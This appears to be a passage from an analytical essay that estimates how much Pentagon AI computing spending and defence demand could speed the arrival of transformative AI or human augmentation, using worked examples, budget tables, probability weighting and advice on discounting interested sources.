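The British and German planners called AI perhaps the biggest technological wildcard in augmentation. They expected it to help people design and adapt new technologies, including those needed for augmentation. AI has already helped with brain implants. The speech experiments at Stanford and Davis relied on neural networks to decode brain signals and language models to choose the most likely words.

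Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He stands to gain from high expectations of AI. He accepted that experiments on living things take time and that clinical trials would slow progress, though he thought better treatments would need shorter trials because their effects would be easier to see.

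In the invented timeline, AI that sped up the shortenable work tenfold would save just under seven years. It could save more by preventing failures. If better models of the brain raised a design's chance of success from 50% to 80%, the expected delay from failures would fall from 10 years to 2.5. The serial steps would remain, including the years a child takes to grow up.

Even so, a large advance in AI could bring augmentation forward by many years, because it would address what the planners consider the main bottleneck, the lack of knowledge about the body. Military demand brings money and volunteers but adds little to that knowledge. It could in principle help indirectly by speeding up AI, but if the Pentagon's data-centre money brings advanced AI forward by about nine days, the resulting medical discoveries will also come about nine days sooner.

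AI could also reduce the military's interest in augmentation. *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come* (Zweibelson, 2023) argues that machines may eventually push human operators to the edge of the battlefield or off it, because people are too slow and their bodies are unsuited to places such as space and the deep ocean. Zweibelson did not expect this within a decade or two, and he thought general AI was decades away, if it was possible at all. Many forecasters now expect general AI much sooner.

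If they are right, capable AI will probably arrive before a safe implant for healthy people, which in the worked example takes until the 2040s even with generous funding. An air force that wanted faster reactions could then let software fly the aircraft, and update it overnight, instead of operating on pilots. It might still want enhanced people to supervise the software, but it would need fewer of them.

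## How should a claim of defence-driven acceleration be weighed?

Anyone can check a claim that defence demand will bring AI or human augmentation forward by working through seven steps in order:

1. Name the capability, and the date when it would have arrived without the defence demand.
2. Separate the money a ministry has requested from the money it has spent.
3. Find the share that reaches the limiting input, meaning whatever is holding development up, such as chips or skilled researchers.
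4. Estimate how much of that share is additional.
5. Subtract delays, including any that the programme itself causes.
6. Convert what is left into time.
7. Attach a probability.

The first step follows Donald Rubin's (1974) standard definition of a causal effect as the difference between what happens after one course of action and what would have happened by the same date after another. The comparison is with a particular alternative, which is rarely doing nothing. The other steps are ordinary forecasting practice. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes how the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments split hard questions into parts and gave numerical probabilities, which could be scored later.

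### A year from the Pentagon's computing plan?

The claim that the Pentagon's AI computing plan brings transformative AI forward by a year specifies a capability but no date. It could mean, for example, that transformative AI is expected in 2036 without the plan and 2035 with it. The claim also needs to specify what would happen without the plan, because the Pentagon would buy some AI chips anyway. The Department of War says it now buys separate, disconnected clusters as needs arise, so the plan's effect is whatever it adds to that practice.

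Congress has approved none of the $46 billion for AI computing. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that in November House Republicans called the reconciliation package dead on arrival without spending cuts. House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers thought a "skinnied down" bill with around $100 billion for defence had better prospects, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. If such a bill cut every part of the $350 billion proposal by the same proportion, AI computing would get about $13 billion.

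The plan has little other funding to rely on. Its $4.2 billion equipment line had no funding in 2025 or 2026 and includes no regular money for 2027, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

The table nevertheless starts with the whole request and subtracts from it in steps. It compares the money with the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026, and uses the conversion formula given earlier, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. The deductions after the second row are invented.

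| Assumption | Money that counts | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon gets everything and spends it in one year | $46.0 billion | 14 days |
| Leave out $12.3 billion for an agency's operations | $33.7 billion | 10 days |
| The Pentagon uses half as large a share of its chips as the companies do to develop new models | $16.9 billion | 5 days |
| Half of that is additional | $8.4 billion | 2.6 days |
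| Private investment doubles before the chips are running | $8.4 billion | 1.3 days |
| The plan has a 20% chance of getting its money | | 6 hours on average |

Leaving out all the operations money may exclude too much, since some of it might rent computers that contractors would own and run, which the plan also covers. The reason for the next deduction is that most of the computers would probably run existing models.

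Some of the money might not be additional, for two reasons. The Department of War wants the plan to eliminate redundancy, so some purchases under the plan would replace ones that military commands would have made anyway. Chips are also scarce, so some of the Pentagon's orders might only displace private ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips was affecting US intelligence agencies.

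The delay arises because the Pentagon wants to install the chips in new data centres that meet the security standards for highly classified work, according to budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop.

Most of these deductions are guesses, but the claim fails even without them. The first row makes the most generous possible assumptions about the money, and it shows a gain of two weeks. Gaining a year through money alone would take $2.9 trillion, 63 times the request.

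### What would rescue the claim

The easiest way to repair a claim that defence demand brings advanced AI sooner is to change the capability it names. It is quite believable that the Pentagon's plan brings frontier models to classified networks a year sooner, and some people who make the larger claim may only have evidence for this smaller one.

The plan could also draw in private money, but each public dollar would have to attract about $62, compared with the 54 cents that Moretti and his colleagues estimated for American aerospace.

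A slump in private investment would help more, but not enough. If the four companies' spending halved and then stayed flat, the full $46 billion would bring progress forward by about three and a half months.

The remaining possibility is pooling several laboratories' chips under one project, which might gain most of a year. The claim could therefore be right if the computing plan became a national project. An order to merge laboratories, or a contract giving one developer the use of the others' chips, would be evidence of this. A request for data centres is not such evidence, because the Pentagon would want them just as much if every laboratory stayed independent.

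### Why unlikely cases dominate

The likeliest outcome may contribute less than half of the average gain from defence demand. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| What happens | Probability | Effect on arrival | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchases | 80% | 0.5 months sooner | +0.4 months |
| A pooled national project | 10% | 12 months sooner | +1.2 months |
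| Restrictive government control | 10% | 6 months later | −0.6 months |
| Average | | | 1.0 month sooner |

If the chance of a national project rises from 10% to 20%, and the chance of ordinary purchases falls to 70%, the average gain rises to about 2 months. If those ten percentage points go to restrictive control instead, the average gain falls to about a third of a month. Doubling the effect of ordinary purchases adds only 0.4 months. Time is therefore better spent estimating the odds of a national project than refining an estimate of what the Pentagon's chips can do.

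The average also matches none of the three outcomes. The original example has an 80% chance of a trivial gain and a 10% chance of a large one, and stating those chances is better than reporting a gain of "one month". In this example, it is defensible to say that there is a 10% chance that military involvement brings AI forward by a year, but saying that it will do so has a 90% chance of being wrong.

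The computing plan should be credited only with the amount it raises the chance of a national project. Suppose that chance is 8% without the plan and 10% with it, and the extra two points come from ordinary purchases. The plan's expected speed-up is then 2% of 11.5 months, or about a week. The other eight points come from other possible causes of a national project, such as a war scare.

Some decisions don't depend on whether defence demand brings advanced AI sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including in the expertise to evaluate AI systems and track trends in what they can do. It contrasts these with policies that assume a date, such as waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers. A one-month shift shouldn't change either kind of policy,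 but a real chance of a one-year shift might change policies that assume a date.

### Which evidence counts for most

Causal studies deserve the most weight because they try to estimate what would have happened without defence demand. The studies of defence research spending are the best available, though their figures are hard to apply to frontier AI.

Documented purchases come next. A signed contract or delivery record shows where the money went, but not what the supplier would have done without it. The records are also incomplete. In November the Pentagon failed its ninth consecutive audit, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Fails 9th Straight Audit*, although 14 of its 25 reporting entities passed.

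Historical analogies rank third. They help identify mechanisms, such as large orders that make chips cheaper, but people tend to choose them from famous successes.

Official statements are evidence of what a government intends, and sometimes of what its staff already use. Scripps News' *Pentagon inks deals with tech giants* reports that, according to Pentagon officials, more than 1.3 million people had used the department's internal AI platform within five months, and some tasks that had taken months now took days. If both claims are true, the armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but this doesn't show when laboratories will build better AI.

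Scenarios come last because adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension. A scenario with a summit, a stolen model and an emergency law can mislead in the same way, though it is still useful for working out what to watch for.

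This order is only a default. A contract that saved a project when its other funding ran out would be better evidence about timing than a careful study of an industry unrelated to the claim.

### Who gains from the claim

Contractors gain if Congress believes that military AI is urgent. Lackey, whose company sells planning software to the armed forces, notes that investors in defence technology companies expect returns, but those companies get less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract money.

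AI laboratories have a commercial reason to tell officials that they are in a race with China, even if the claim is true. They want customers, and may also want the government's help with electricity and permits. In May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's secure networks.

Agencies want bigger budgets, so they have an interest in saying that more money would speed up their work. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* reports a warning from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that without the reconciliation money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast". He is surely right that the Pentagon would buy less, but the tradeoff he had in mind was between cheap autonomous weapons and more elaborate ones, which has little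 to do with when AGI arrives.

The committees that resist such requests also have an interest in the outcome, because they write the annual spending bills and lose influence when money bypasses those bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress in areas such as munitions and drones needs steady funding, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. House appropriators called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk. Both committees' objections may still be correct, since AI chips need regular replacement and therefore steady funding.

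Campaigners for restraint also have an interest in the claim, because an arms race that is speeding up AI is a good reason to demand limits. Contractors and campaigners can therefore both exaggerate the effect, whether they present it as a promise or a warning. Their agreement may not be independent confirmation, since both may be repeating the same budget headline.

A reader can discount for a speaker's interest by asking how likely the speaker would be to make the same claim if it were false. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, and thinks a contractor would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the contractor should raise the reader's estimate only to 10.5%. A statement that weakens the speaker's own case deserves more weight. For example, the official in charge of the Pentagon's accounts said that the drone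 money was going into existing systems, which made it harder to present that money as spending on new science.

None of this applies to facts that others can check. Common Dreams is a campaigning outlet that opposes the military budget, but Hegseth does not deny that the Pentagon failed its audit, although he disputes how bad the result was. Whether an argument holds likewise depends on its premises, whoever makes it.

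### Counting the same demand twice

A forecast fitted to recent trends in compute or capability already includes the effect of defence demand in those years. If military contracts helped to pay for chips in 2025, the 2025 figures include those chips, along with any that investors paid for because they expected a race with China. Defence demand should therefore move the forecast date only if it differs from the level implied by the trend.

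Suppose defence has been buying a steady 2% of all AI compute, and total compute grows fivefold a year. If defence's share then rises to 6% and private purchases stay on their old path, total compute reaches any given level about nine days sooner. Treating the whole 6% as new would give 14 days. The error is small here because defence's share is small, but it would matter much more in a field that depends on military money. If the military budget stayed flat while the industry grew rapidly, that would suggest AI will arrive slightly later than the trend implies.

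Experts' AI forecasts can already include the effect of defence demand. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), some participants said that the prospect of a race between the United States and China had influenced their AI timelines, and some mentioned federal actions that they thought had already shortened timelines. Subtracting six months from such a forecast to account for the race would count its effect twice.

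Budget figures can be double counted in a simpler way. Greenberg Traurig gives a total of $58.5 billion for AI and the Pentagon's project to link its command networks. That total already includes the $46 billion for computing.

An unmet expectation also counts as a change. A forecaster who assumed in April that Congress would approve the whole computing plan should now make their predicted date later, by two weeks at most.
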